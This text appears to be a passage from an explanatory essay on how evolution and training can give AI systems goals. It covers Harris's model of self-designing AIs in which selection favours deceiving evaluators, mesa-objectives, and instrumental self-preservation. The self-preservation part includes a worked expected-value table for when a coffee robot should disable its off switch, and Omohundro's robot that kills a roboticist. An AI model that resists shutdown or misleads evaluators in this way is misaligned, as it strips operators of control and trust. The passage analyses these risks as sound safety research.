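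After Muir took his hens from a commercial line, breeders selected that line for productivity in single-bird cages for another 20 years. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) compares the resulting hens with Muir's group-selected hens and a control line from the original stock. The commercial hens produced the most eggs in single-bird cages, but the group-selected hens produced the most in cages of twelve. By 58 weeks of age, 89% of the commercial hens in cages of twelve had died, compared with 54% of the control hens and 20% of the group-selected hens.

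A hen that lives alone has nobody to peck, so the breeders cannot have been rewarding aggression directly. Muir and colleagues draw on Griffing's theoretical work, which distinguished a gene's effect on an animal's own performance from its effect on nearby animals. If genes that increase a hen's own output also tend to make her more harmful to others, selection for output will increase the harm even if the harm never affects a score. In the Price equation, a trait only has to be correlated with fitness for selection to change it, whether or not the trait causes fitness.

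Twenty years of commercial breeding may have changed many things besides social behaviour, so the comparison between the lines is not a clean test. The researchers also left the beaks untrimmed and the lights fully on, which made the pecking worse than on a commercial farm. Muir's team ran a better-controlled experiment with Japanese quail. They selected two populations for weight at 43 days by the same procedure, varying only whether the birds lived with relatives or with randomly chosen birds. Weight responded about ten times as strongly to selection when relatives lived together. With random cage-mates, the response was not distinguishable from zero. Fighting and cannibalism killed 6.6% of the birds housed with relatives and 8.5% of the others.

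The quail experiment scored individuals in both populations. But a bird that harmed its relatives also harmed birds likely to carry the same genes, as in Hamilton's rule. A selector can therefore make self-serving behaviour less successful without measuring it, by changing which individuals live together or by judging them as a group.

### Harris's model of AIs that design their successors

Random mutation usually produces offspring that resemble their parents, but AI systems that designed their own successors could change almost everything in one round of redesign. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this possibility as an endless branching tree of programs, in which each program proposes successors with certain probabilities. People do not control these probabilities, but they decide how much computing power to give to each program's successors,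 and this amount is the program's fitness.

For example, suppose 10 units of a program are running, its fitness is 2, and it proposes one successor with 70% probability and another with 30%. The next generation contains 14 units of the first and 6 of the second. People could set the fitness by measuring performance on a task, or by talking to the systems and judging them.

With exact copying, mean fitness rises under such a selector. Applying the Price equation to fitness itself gives a version of a theorem by the statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher: in each generation, mean fitness increases by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. Among the four programs above, task output has a mean of 7 and a variance of 5, so mean output rises by 5/7, to about 7.71.

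Redesign brings back the transmission term, which can be negative and as large as the redesign allows. Harris's simplest counterexample is a chain in which every program proposes exactly one successor. If the fitness values are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, mean fitness halves in every generation. The selector can give each successive program less computing power, but it has no alternative to favour.

Even when there are alternatives, a program's current score can be a misleading guide to its long-run success. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. Starting from one unit of each, A's line contains 3, 3 and 3 units in the next three generations, while B's contains 1, 2 and 4 and then keeps doubling. Harris calls the long-run growth factor of a program's line its *lineage exponent*,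 which is 1 for A and 2 for B. Programs whose lines keep producing fit successors prevail in the long run, and they may not have the highest scores at the start.

Harris then adds a condition called *η-locking*. Every program must have at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only further locked copies. If the fitness that programs can reach also has an upper limit, mean fitness converges to the highest reachable value. This happens because a good program's locked line keeps growing at that program's rate even if all its redesigned successors are worse, and slower-growing lines shrink to a negligible share of the population.

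A weaker condition requires each program to have at least probability η of producing a successor that is no less fit than itself. The long-run growth rate is then at least η times the highest reachable fitness. With η = 0.1 and a highest fitness of 10, this lower bound is only 1, and mean fitness can keep fluctuating. If fitness has no upper limit, a large share of the population can repeatedly have very low fitness even with locking.

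When locking holds and fitness has a limit, locked programs eventually make up almost the whole population. Nearly every program then copies itself exactly, although the selector never scored self-copying. This doesn't show that the programs want to be copied, because Harris assumes that locked copies arise and describes a program's proposals as a mechanical result of its code. People could bring about the weaker condition by having every program submit itself as one of its possible successors.

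High fitness need not be good for people either. Harris shows that if the average usefulness of programs at each level of fitness varies smoothly and within limits, the population's usefulness converges to the average among programs with the highest reachable fitness, which could be low. The result fails if a single bad program can cause unlimited damage, since a few may keep appearing even when the population's average is excellent.

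Harris adds deception to the model by supposing that total fitness is the sum of two contributions, one from genuine capability and one from misleading human evaluators. The two are independent, so a program can have any combination of them, and its successors inherit each separately. If locking holds and fitness has a limit, evolution drives both contributions to their highest reachable values.

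Suppose, for instance, that capability adds at most 8 to a program's fitness and deception at most 3. A program with the maximum of both has a fitness of 11, the highest possible, while an equally capable honest program has a fitness of 8. If the two types start in equal numbers and copy themselves exactly, the deceptive type will be about 24 times as common after ten generations.

The result depends on these assumptions. If each point gained by misleading evaluators took away two points of useful work, the honest program would have the highest total. Honesty would also win if evaluators caught deception often enough that attempting it reduced a program's allocation. So the model shows that selection will increase deception if deception benefits a program and no loss offsets the gain. The model doesn't address how often real evaluators create those conditions, which is an empirical question.

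Harris proposes capping fitness and basing it on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. Misleading people would then no longer increase a program's fitness, because their impressions wouldn't affect how many copies it gets. Harris acknowledges that programs could still exploit the objective measure.

In the earlier cases, Sims, Krcah and GenProg's users all relied on automatic measures, and Ofria's organisms passed an automatic test by behaving differently in it. Objective scoring may therefore remove selection for deceiving people but not for misleading behaviour under test. Harris's model also leaves out communication between AI systems and any ability to adapt to what people do, which could matter a great deal for deception.

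### Does the selector fix the meta-objective?

Choosing a selector almost by definition fixes the meta-objective, the criterion for keeping variants. That criterion depends on the whole process that determines which variants get copied, including parts that nobody wrote down. Ofria's written rule was to delete programs that copied themselves faster, but in practice the process deleted only those that were faster on one particular set of inputs, and the rest multiplied in the normal environment. Similarly, a judge who scores only task output also selects for survival if programs can disappear before they are scored.

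The selection criterion determines which variants become more common. It can't select variants that never arise, and changes introduced in copying or redesign may outweigh its effect. It also doesn't determine what happens inside the systems it selects.

The Price equation can show this last limit if z stands for a goal instead of a behaviour. Let z be 1 for a program that wants to survive and 0 for any other. Suppose only one of the four programs in the example has this goal, the one that spends 0.6 of its effort on protection. The share of programs with the goal starts at 25%, then rises to about 36% if selection is by survival or falls to about 14% if it is by output.

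Suppose the same program instead protects itself through a fixed routine, without any goal. All four programs behave as before and leave the same numbers of copies, but the share that wants to survive stays at zero. If some copies of the program had the goal and others had the routine, selection would favour neither, because their fitness would be equal.

Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers were mistaken about what had evolved in their networks. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn during their lives which objects were food and which were poison. They changed the edible objects in every generation so that the networks could not inherit the answer. Some networks scored very well despite having almost no internal connections and ignoring most of what they sensed. The researchers had always presented food and poison alternately,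 so a network could succeed by eating every second item. These networks scored the same as one that had learned about the objects, although they had learned nothing about them.

The same reasoning applies to motives. *The behavioral selection model* estimates how strongly training favours a pattern of thought from the actions the pattern would choose and how much those actions increase its influence on the deployed system. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* names two other kinds of pattern that can do as well as fitness-seekers. *Schemers* want this influence as a means to some long-term goal. *Kludges* pursue a collection of narrower aims, such as flattering the user, that happened to lead to selection in training. Selection based only on behaviour can't distinguish the three while they act alike, so the outcome depends on which arises first or most often.

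People can sometimes separate such mechanisms by changing the test. When Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune presented the objects in random order, agents could no longer succeed by eating every second item. A selector could also score a system's internal workings directly, if people knew how to measure them. A goal would then affect fitness even when it made no difference to behaviour.

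## How selection can put goals inside a system

Selection keeps a program because of its behavior, and very different mechanisms can produce the same behavior. Suppose selection in a simulated world has produced animals that eat green plants. One animal has a *fixed response*: it walks to anything green and eats it. Another has an *internal reward*, a signal that rises when its energy rises. It knows nothing about plants at birth, but after a few chance meals it learns to eat them just as reliably. A third has an explicitly represented goal, such as high energy, and a model of what different foods do. It compares the likely results of its options and chooses a plant.

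Only the animal that compares results has an inner goal in Hubinger and colleagues' strict sense. An internal reward signal shapes habits, but an animal can have one without wanting the signal or anything else.

The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* describes simulations in which agents on a grid gather food and water and avoid hazards. Only mutation changes their networks, so each agent follows the same rules all its life. Those rules may still be more than simple responses, since the chess program Stockfish learns nothing during a game but still searches for good moves.

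The three animals behave alike as long as green plants are nourishing. Researchers could tell them apart by making the plants poisonous, provided the animals' ancestors had never faced a similar change. If they had, selection might already have produced a special rule for it.

| Machinery | Green plants begin to cause damage | The animal sees that the plants are poisonous before eating any |
|---|---|---|
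| Fixed response to green | Keeps eating them | Keeps eating them |
| Internal reward, no planning | Stops after some bad meals | Eats them until bad meals change the habit |
| Represented goal and a model of food | Stops once its model changes | Leaves them alone |

Psychologists have given rats a test like the one in the last column. In a study published in 1981, Adams and Dickinson taught rats to press a lever for sugar pellets and then, away from the lever, made the pellets cause nausea. When the rats were returned to the lever, which now delivered nothing, they pressed it less than rats that the pellets had never made sick. The rats had apparently been pressing partly because they expected pellets.

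Researchers can also look inside an artificial system for a part that rates situations. If they find one and reverse its output, a system that uses the ratings to plan should change course at once. A system that only learns from the ratings should acquire new habits gradually, and fixed responses should stay the same.

### Agents that inherit their own reward

In 1991 the computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman built a population of agents that inherited an internal reward. They asked whether agents could learn with natural selection as the only feedback (*Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, 1992). The agents lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees to hide in and walls to bump into.

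Each agent inherited two small neural networks. The *action network* chose a move from what the agent sensed, and the *evaluation network* turned the same information into a number for how good the situation was. Learning worked like this:

1. The evaluation network rates the agent's situation at, say, 0.4.
2. The action network picks a move, and the agent lands on a plant and eats it.
3. The evaluation network rates the new situation at 0.7.
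4. Because the rating rose, the learning rule makes that move more likely in similar situations. A fall would have made it less likely.

The evaluation network never changed during an agent's life. Offspring inherited mutated versions of both networks as they had been at the parent's birth, so they inherited nothing the parent had learned. An agent whose ratings rose near carnivores would train itself to approach them, and would probably leave few offspring. Selection could therefore improve the ratings through the behaviour they reinforced, although nobody had decided what the ratings should favour.

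The setup made a good evaluation network somewhat easier to evolve. Batali and Grundy (1996) point out in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that the network received the agent's health and energy as inputs, and that those two quantities determined which agents died and which reproduced. A good evaluation network only had to give high ratings when these inputs were high.

Ackley and Littman compared this population with others that had only evolution, only learning, fixed random networks, or random movement. They found that populations with both learning and evolution survived to the end of the simulation more often than those with just one. But they reported no statistical tests and left out many of the settings that another team would need to repeat the experiment.

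Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the experiment and ran 4,000 trials for each kind of population. They measured how long all the agents in a trial took to die out, and stopped each trial at 2,000 steps.

| Population | Mean survival in steps | Trials still going at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075.5 | 479 |
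| Learning only | 1,014.6 | 347 |
| Fixed random networks | 905.4 | 133 |
| Random movement | 863.8 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 836.9 | 92 |

Combining evolution and learning again worked best, but the inherited evaluation explains only part of its success. Agents in the learning-only population learned from evaluations that evolution had not improved, yet achieved nearly two-thirds of the combination's gain over fixed random networks. Evolution alone did worse than moving at random, probably because 2,000 steps leave selection little time to help, while mutation does damage from the start. The design of the agents mattered more than evolution. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of soft if-then rules, learning alone gave a mean survival of 1,149 steps.

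Ackley and Littman also followed one successful population for more than three million steps. Some behaviour that agents at first had to learn, such as approaching plants, gradually became innate, which biologists call the Baldwin effect. Once the innate behaviour was good enough, a bad evaluation network did an agent little harm, and selection stopped keeping the evaluations accurate. Ackley and Littman called this *shielding*. An agent in such a population can behave well even though its internal reward favours different behaviour. If its circumstances changed so that it had to learn more, the faulty reward would begin to affect how it behaved.

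### Rewards that differ from fitness

Selection might seem bound to favour an internal reward that tracks fitness as closely as possible. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, show why it often would not. They define the best reward function for an agent as

r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- r is a candidate reward function, which assigns a number to each state the agent can be in. The agent's learning method tries to increase these numbers.
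- h is the history of the agent's life in one environment while it learns from r.
- F(h) is the fitness of that history, which the outer process measures. The agent never has to see it.
- E is the average over the environments in which the agent might find itself.
- "argmax" picks the r for which this average is highest.

The best reward is whichever one leads the learner to the fittest life, and the definition does not require r to resemble F.

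One of their experiments puts an agent on a six-by-six grid that barriers divide into four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating keeps the agent from being hungry for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, thirst has a 10% chance of returning at each step.

Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. These are the values for the best one:

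| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent scores slightly higher on this scale if it isn't thirsty, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalized thirst in this way. Performance peaked when the penalty was 0.04, the difference shown in the top row, and agents with a much stronger aversion to thirst drank so much that they ate too little. The bottom row oddly gives a higher value to eating while thirsty, but the agent was so rarely free of hunger that little can be concluded from this.

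The penalty probably helps because fitness arrives too late to teach the agent about water. With food at least five moves away, there is at least a 41% chance that thirst returns before the agent reaches it, and then the trip to the water appears to have achieved nothing. A small immediate reward for quenching thirst teaches the useful habit directly. An agent with unlimited time to learn would need it less.

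In another experiment, there was no food for the first half of the agents' lives. The best reward function still favoured opening the boxes that would later contain food, so the agents practised opening them while they were still empty.

Water is only a means to fitness here, but the best reward treats relief from thirst as good in itself. Suppose the water were a charging point and the agent earned fitness only by delivering parcels. By the same reasoning, selection could favour an internal reward for a full battery, and agents might then learn to keep themselves charged when there was nothing to deliver, although nobody had asked them to maintain themselves. But the experiment shows only which rewards would do best, because Singh and colleagues tried every candidate in a fixed set instead of evolving them.

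Batali and Grundy did evolve internal rewards, and they removed the convenient health and energy signals. In one of their worlds, the environment is a string of four bits and each action flips one of them. A string with exactly two 1s adds to fitness, one with more subtracts from it, and one with fewer has no effect. The agent gets no signal showing which strings are good. In some of the worlds, populations evolved evaluations accurate enough to make learning worthwhile. The evaluations also systematically misrepresented the world, which could improve behaviour, for instance by making important features easier to learn.

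An internal reward can also work against reproduction. In *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) simulated agents that decided when to mate. Agents that learned from a reward based on energy chose to mate less, and adding a reward for mating removed this effect. Selection therefore does not automatically favour a reward for staying well fed, and a lineage whose members learned only to look after themselves would die out.

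### From internal rewards to inner goals

An agent that can plan needs a way to rate possible futures. It can't use its reward signal for this, because the signal covers only what has already happened. *Reward Function Design* explains that one common design rates plans with a learned *value function*, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation. Training moves this estimate closer to the actual reward, but the two can differ in unfamiliar situations.

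In the thirst experiment, the selection criterion was the number of steps without hunger. The best reward by that criterion included relief from thirst, and from this reward the agent learned to value the corner with the water. If a planning agent used these values, it might head for that corner even after someone had moved the water. Its working goal would then be twice removed from the criterion that selected its ancestors.

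Hubinger and colleagues call that criterion the base objective and the working goal the mesa-objective. They distinguish both from the *behavioural objective*, the goal an ideal observer would infer from the system's actions. A bottle cap holds water in, as its designer intended, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. It therefore has a purpose and a rather trivial behavioural objective, but no mesa-objective.

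A system may learn to search without anyone designing it to, because planning can solve tasks that would otherwise need a separate rule for every situation. After training, the system acts on its mesa-objective, and the base objective no longer affects what it does. If the two objectives differ, the system can competently pursue the wrong result. Hubinger and colleagues say that researchers have a very poor understanding of the conditions that produce such systems.

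### People and genetic fitness

Evolution is the only process known to have produced goal-directed minds without a designer. The people it produced care about food, sex, status and their children, but seldom about genetic fitness itself. A man who donates sperm can have dozens of genetic children with very little effort, yet few men feel any urge to do it. Many people use contraception and are glad that it prevents pregnancy.

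In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute treat this as a warning. Natural selection favoured the spread of genes, and it produced humans with a taste for sweetness, which helped them find energy-rich food. Humans now make sweeteners that satisfy this taste but have no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to produce similarly strange preferences, which would become visible only when a system had enough power to satisfy them in new ways.

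Kaj Sotala argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) that evolution selects for particular traits, such as enjoying food or wanting sex, and that fitness measures how strongly it selects for them. He says people still pursue the things that selection made their ancestors pursue. If anything, he takes this as weak evidence that an AI would keep the goals its training favoured as it became more capable.

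Alexander Turner, who denies that an agent trained on reward must want reward, argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes can't easily locate a learned concept in an adult brain and attach a desire to it. People learn concepts such as death or genetic fitness during their lives, and each brain may store them differently. Genes can wire up simple reactions to pain or sweetness, and learning builds the rest. On this account, evolution had no practical way to make people want genetic fitness, and learning must be part of any explanation of why people fear death.

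Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes a related comparison between evolution and AI training. Some writers argue that evolution built human brains, which then advanced far faster than evolution could, and that AI training will likewise produce an inner process that improves faster than training does. They expect a "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in ability after which a system may stop behaving well. Pope replies that people advanced so quickly because culture let them pass on what they learned, most of which had been lost at death in earlier generations. Ordinary AI training already accumulates what a model learns, so he does not expect a similar leap.

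He also disputes that modern people are like a trained system that fails in a new environment. A child who grows up with ice cream learns from eating it. Ancestral and modern people are therefore the results of two training runs with different experiences, and we should expect someone whose brain rewards eating ice cream to come to like it.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects to dropping evolution from the discussion entirely. If we could not use an episode as evidence about others once we could explain it, we would also have to reject most arguments from comparable cases.

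Sotala seems right about what selection does. The Price equation uses fitness to weight each parent and measures the change in traits. But this doesn't remove Yudkowsky and Soares's worry, because a designer usually cares about the overall result. Sims wanted creatures that could travel, but selection, though it worked as described, favoured tall ones that fell over.

Pope's argument about ice cream helps more when designers set the reward, because they can try not to reward what they don't want the system to like. If an outer process evolves the reward instead, as in Ackley and Littman's experiment, nobody has checked what that reward favours, and the comparison with people is closer.

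Hubinger and colleagues offer the human case only as an illustration and, to some extent, a proof of possibility. It shows that selection can produce creatures that look after themselves and pursue goals other than fitness, but we can't infer from one lineage of animals how often artificial selection would do so.

### Several motives for one behaviour

*The behavioral selection model* implies that training can leave a system's motives undecided, because it acts only on behaviour. A simple calculation shows when this happens. Compare two motives, A and B, over n rounds of selection:

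final odds of A to B = starting odds × (fitness of A ÷ fitness of B)ⁿ

Suppose A is a desire to be selected, B is a desire to do the assigned task, and B starts out nine times as common. If both motives lead to the same behaviour in every round, their fitness is equal, so the ratio in brackets is 1 and B will still be nine times as common after a million rounds.

Suppose that the desire to be selected also leads systems to exploit occasional scoring mistakes, which makes A 1% fitter. After 500 rounds, the odds have shifted toward A by a factor of about 145, and A is 16 times as common as B. If a check caught the exploitation and made A 1% less fit instead, B would become far more common than A.

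It is hard to estimate how likely each motive is at the start, because simplicity is a weak guide when nobody knows how a large network represents motives. Two motives also may not produce the same behaviour throughout training. Even a small, consistent difference, such as the time a system spends working out how to get selected, can determine which motive selection favours over many rounds.

The same applies to self-concern. If a system's survival never conflicts with its task during training, whether the system values survival for its own sake may depend on how it acquired its motives.

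### Is mutation special?

Animals evolved through mutation and selection, whereas engineers usually train neural networks by gradient descent. Mutation and gradient descent are more alike than they look, so this difference doesn't show that only an evolved machine could come to have values.

In gradient descent, a computer measures a network's error with a number called the *loss*. It calculates how the loss would change if each of the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, changed slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, compare this with a procedure that never calculates such directions:

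1. Add a small random number to every weight.
2. Measure the loss again.
3. Keep the mutation if the loss has not risen. If it has risen by ΔU, keep the mutation with probability e^(−βΔU), and otherwise restore the old weights.
4. Repeat.

The number β controls how strict the selection is. They prove that for very small mutations, the average path of each weight follows

average change per step = −(βσ²/2) × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

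where σ is the typical size of a mutation. This is the formula for gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. Mutations point in all directions, but selection keeps more of those that lower the loss. Over many runs, the sideways movements cancel and the downhill ones remain.

If selection rejects every mutation that raises the loss, the network moves downhill by an average of about 0.4σ per attempted mutation, where σ is the mutation size, no matter how steep the slope is. With mutations of size 0.01 on a steady slope, 100 attempts move the network about 0.4 downhill. Over the same 100 attempts, it typically wanders only about 0.07 in a direction that doesn't affect the loss.

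Whitelam and colleagues also tested the result on a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights, which had to reproduce a sine wave. The average of 100 mutated networks was almost identical to the one that gradient descent produced. Individual runs varied around it, and the match failed when the mutations were too large.

So if gradient descent could not give a network a goal, small mutations selected on the same loss would not do so on average either. Mutation therefore can't be what lets evolution produce values.

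Runs can still differ. Where many settings of the weights have equally low loss, gradient descent has no slope to follow and stops. Mutation keeps changing the weights, and may turn a network that wants doors into one that wants red things. For finite β, Whitelam and colleagues show that the chance of finding a particular network eventually becomes proportional to e^(−βU), where U is its loss. Networks with equal loss are then equally likely. If three times as many of these weight settings produced a desire for doors as for red things, the desire for doors would be three times as common. Real training may stop long before this happens, so the starting point and the path can still determine the motive.

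The proof covers one network at a time and a loss that depends only on that network's weights. Whitelam and colleagues exclude populations of networks that communicate and mutations that change a network's structure. The proof also doesn't apply to a system like Tierra, where a program's success depends on its neighbours and there is no fixed loss. Someone who thinks evolution is special could still point to those interactions, or to the fact that evolution selects among long lifetimes of learning.

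Even so, evolved rewards don't depend on any particular search method. Singh and colleagues found their penalty for thirst by trying every reward function on a list, without mutation or gradients. The penalty won because thirst prevented eating and the agents had limited time to learn this. It would have had the same advantage in any search that could find it.

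## Self-preservation as a means to other goals

An agent can have a reason to protect itself even if no selection or training ever favoured survival. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even though nobody gave it a fear of death.

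The argument has four premises:

1. The robot acts to bring about a final goal, which is a result it pursues for its own sake.
2. It foresees that this result is less likely if someone switches it off.
3. It can do something to prevent the shutdown.
4. Preventing the shutdown helps the goal more than leaving the switch alone would.

If all four premises are true, a robot that picks the best means to its goal will prevent the shutdown. Omohundro's one-sentence version, about a robot whose goal is to play good chess, leaves out the fourth premise. He rejects the objection that the argument works only for evolved systems and applies it to anything trying to accomplish something, including companies and committees.

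In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) calls self-protection a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless something counteracts it. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do so.

A reason of this kind can still lead to extreme behaviour. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagines that the chess robot expects a roboticist to keep trying to unplug it. The robot then has a reason to kill the roboticist, and nothing in its goal, which concerns only chess, counts against doing so. It also has reasons to store its data in several places and to acquire more computing power.

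### When protecting the off switch is worth it

Suppose the coffee robot values delivery at 1 and everything else at 0, so the expected value of an action is the chance that the coffee arrives. The robot succeeds 90% of the time if it stays on, but there is a 30% chance that someone will switch it off before it returns. It could rule out a shutdown by disabling the switch first, but the delay would lower its chance of success to 85%, because the café might close.

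If the robot leaves the switch alone, the coffee arrives with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Disabling the switch raises this to 0.85, so the robot disables it. In general, disabling the switch is the better choice if

d > (1 − p)s + pr

where

- d is the chance that the coffee arrives if the robot disables the switch,
- p is the chance of a shutdown if it doesn't,
- s is its chance of success if it leaves the switch alone and stays on,
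- r is the chance that the coffee arrives anyway after a shutdown.

In the first case, r is zero. The table adds a case with a smaller risk of shutdown and one in which a better robot takes over after a shutdown.

| Situation | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch | Switch itself off at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% risk of shutdown, no replacement | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 5% risk of shutdown, no replacement | 0.855 | 0.85 | 0 |
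| 30% risk of shutdown, replacement succeeds 95% of the time | 0.915 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

In the last case, the robot should switch itself off, because doing so makes the coffee most likely to arrive. A robot that also valued its own survival as an end might refuse.

In the second case, the robot would still be better off if nobody could switch it off, but it would lose slightly more by preventing a shutdown than it would gain. The philosopher Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that discussions of AI often miss this difference between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow pursue his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take to get it.

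Bostrom limits the argument to final goals that extend some way into the future. A robot that wanted only to deliver the coffee this once would have no reason to preserve itself afterwards. But even a goal that seems limited can give an agent a reason to keep running. Bostrom describes an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep counting them, since each check slightly raises its confidence that there really are 32. If checking has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it has a reason to continue indefinitely. Even a very small penalty for using energy or time would eventually outweigh the benefit of another check.

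The argument also doesn't imply that a particular machine must survive. If an exact copy of the robot is already on its way to the café, the robot may lose little by being deleted. A programmer who leaves its body intact but makes it want tea is a greater threat. This fits Bostrom's point that agents with copies might care more about their goals than about any one copy. Omohundro expects copies would usually still want to preserve themselves, because each would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

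### Whether the system has final goals

Stockfish has a goal in Hubinger and colleagues' strict sense, but it doesn't satisfy the second premise because it can't represent a shutdown. Other systems might not satisfy the first premise. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the dispute over whether advanced AI systems will have goals. Joseph Carlsmith argues that goals are useful for complex work in the real world, so developers may build them in, or training may produce them unintentionally. Eric Drexler argues that people can and should build advanced AI without goals of the relevant kind.

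Some researchers reply to views like Drexler's that a system can't complete long and difficult tasks without something like wanting. Suppose a system has to get a factory built. It can't plan every step in advance, because suppliers may go bankrupt and officials may refuse permits. It has to notice each obstacle and find another way to the same result. If it does this reliably, we can describe it as wanting the factory, whatever is happening inside it. An attempt to shut it down would then be another obstacle to get around.

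This reply makes the first premise more plausible for systems that do such work, but the last step doesn't follow. People could ask a system at every stage which action would best advance the factory, then ask it how to demolish the factory. It might answer both questions well without any lasting preference for either result. The people, prompts and software together would be pursuing a factory, and people could change that aim by changing the prompt. A system could also be good at replacing bankrupt suppliers while treating an operator's order to stop as part of its task. We therefore can't infer from a system's persistence over a long task whether it will resist its operators.

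Training can also produce protective behaviour that outlasts its use. Bales and colleagues describe an agent that Shah and colleagues trained to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters. The agent learned to collect shields, which helped against attacks, and kept collecting them in places without monsters, where doing so wasted effort. An agent that collected shields only for protection, and understood that there were no monsters, would have stopped. This example, like the reward for relieving thirst in Singh and colleagues' simulation, shows that learning can separate something useful from the purpose it served. It doesn't show whether the agent had come to want shields or just had a habit of picking them up.

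### The power-seeking theorems

The coffee robot shows that one simple goal can give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* is the much broader claim that certain means, including survival, would be useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical version of this claim. It models the world as a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a fixed set of states by choosing actions. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy chooses the actions that collect the most reward. "Reward" here describes what the agent is trying to achieve, and needn't involve any training.

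Suppose an agent can either enter an "off" state, where it stays forever, or walk down a corridor and choose one of two rooms to stay in forever. The reward values 1, 0.5 and 0 can be assigned to the off state and the two rooms in six ways. The off state gets the highest value in two of these assignments, and a room gets it in the other four. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward should therefore avoid the off state in those four cases. With nine rooms and ten different reward values, the off state would be best in only one assignment in ten.

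The theorem generalises this kind of counting. When the choices available after one action include a copy of those available after another, plus some extra ones, at least as many reward functions favour the first action as the second. Environments where people can shut an agent down often have this structure, because shutdown leaves the agent one outcome and staying on leaves it several.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as

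POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- s is the agent's current state.
- γ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much weight the agent gives to later rewards.
- R is a reward function, and R(s) is the reward it assigns to the current state.
- V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onward, with later rewards discounted by γ.
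- E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent doesn't control where it starts, and the factor in front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the power of the off state is ½, the average of one such number. A state from which the agent can choose between two places to stay has a power of ⅔, because the larger of two such numbers averages ⅔.

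The theorem doesn't require the agent to want power or survival, but it does depend on how far ahead the agent looks. If the agent cares only about the next state, it compares the off state with the corridor, and under random rewards each is equally likely to be better. The theorem also permits exceptions, such as an agent whose only goal is to reach the off state. For that agent, shutdown is optimal, and the off state gives it maximal power by this definition.

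Turner and colleagues assume that the agent acts optimally. Turner and Tadepalli drop this assumption in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, because trained agents may be far from optimal and can't observe the whole world. They study decision procedures that can be pointed at different outcomes by changing a parameter, as a robot's search for coffee could be turned into a search for tea, and find similar tendencies in a broad class of them. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) extend the analysis to goals that an agent learns. They argue that an agent that learns one of the goals compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

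*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that Turner and Tadepalli's result describes tendencies across many possible objectives and doesn't establish anything about any particular agent. It leaves open whether today's trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable. Turner, the lead author on the theorems, denies that agents trained on reward must try to maximise it, so he doesn't treat the training reward as the goal to use in the theorems.

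### Gallow's and Thorstad's objections

Gallow tests Bostrom's thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia with randomly chosen desires. He assumes that no outcome is likely to satisfy her more than any other, and that how much she wants one outcome is independent of how much she wants another. Under these assumptions, she is equally likely to prefer either action in a single choice between two. This includes a choice between allowing a shutdown and preventing it, since her random desires may concern what happens after she is gone.

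The odds change when one action leads to further choices. Suppose Sia can either take the first of five prizes or wait and later choose from the other four. If her desires for the prizes are independent and have the same probability distribution, the first has a one in five chance of being her favourite, so she waits with a probability of four in five. The same calculation applies to the off state and the rooms, so Gallow's results support the tendency that Turner and colleagues describe, at least in cases like this.

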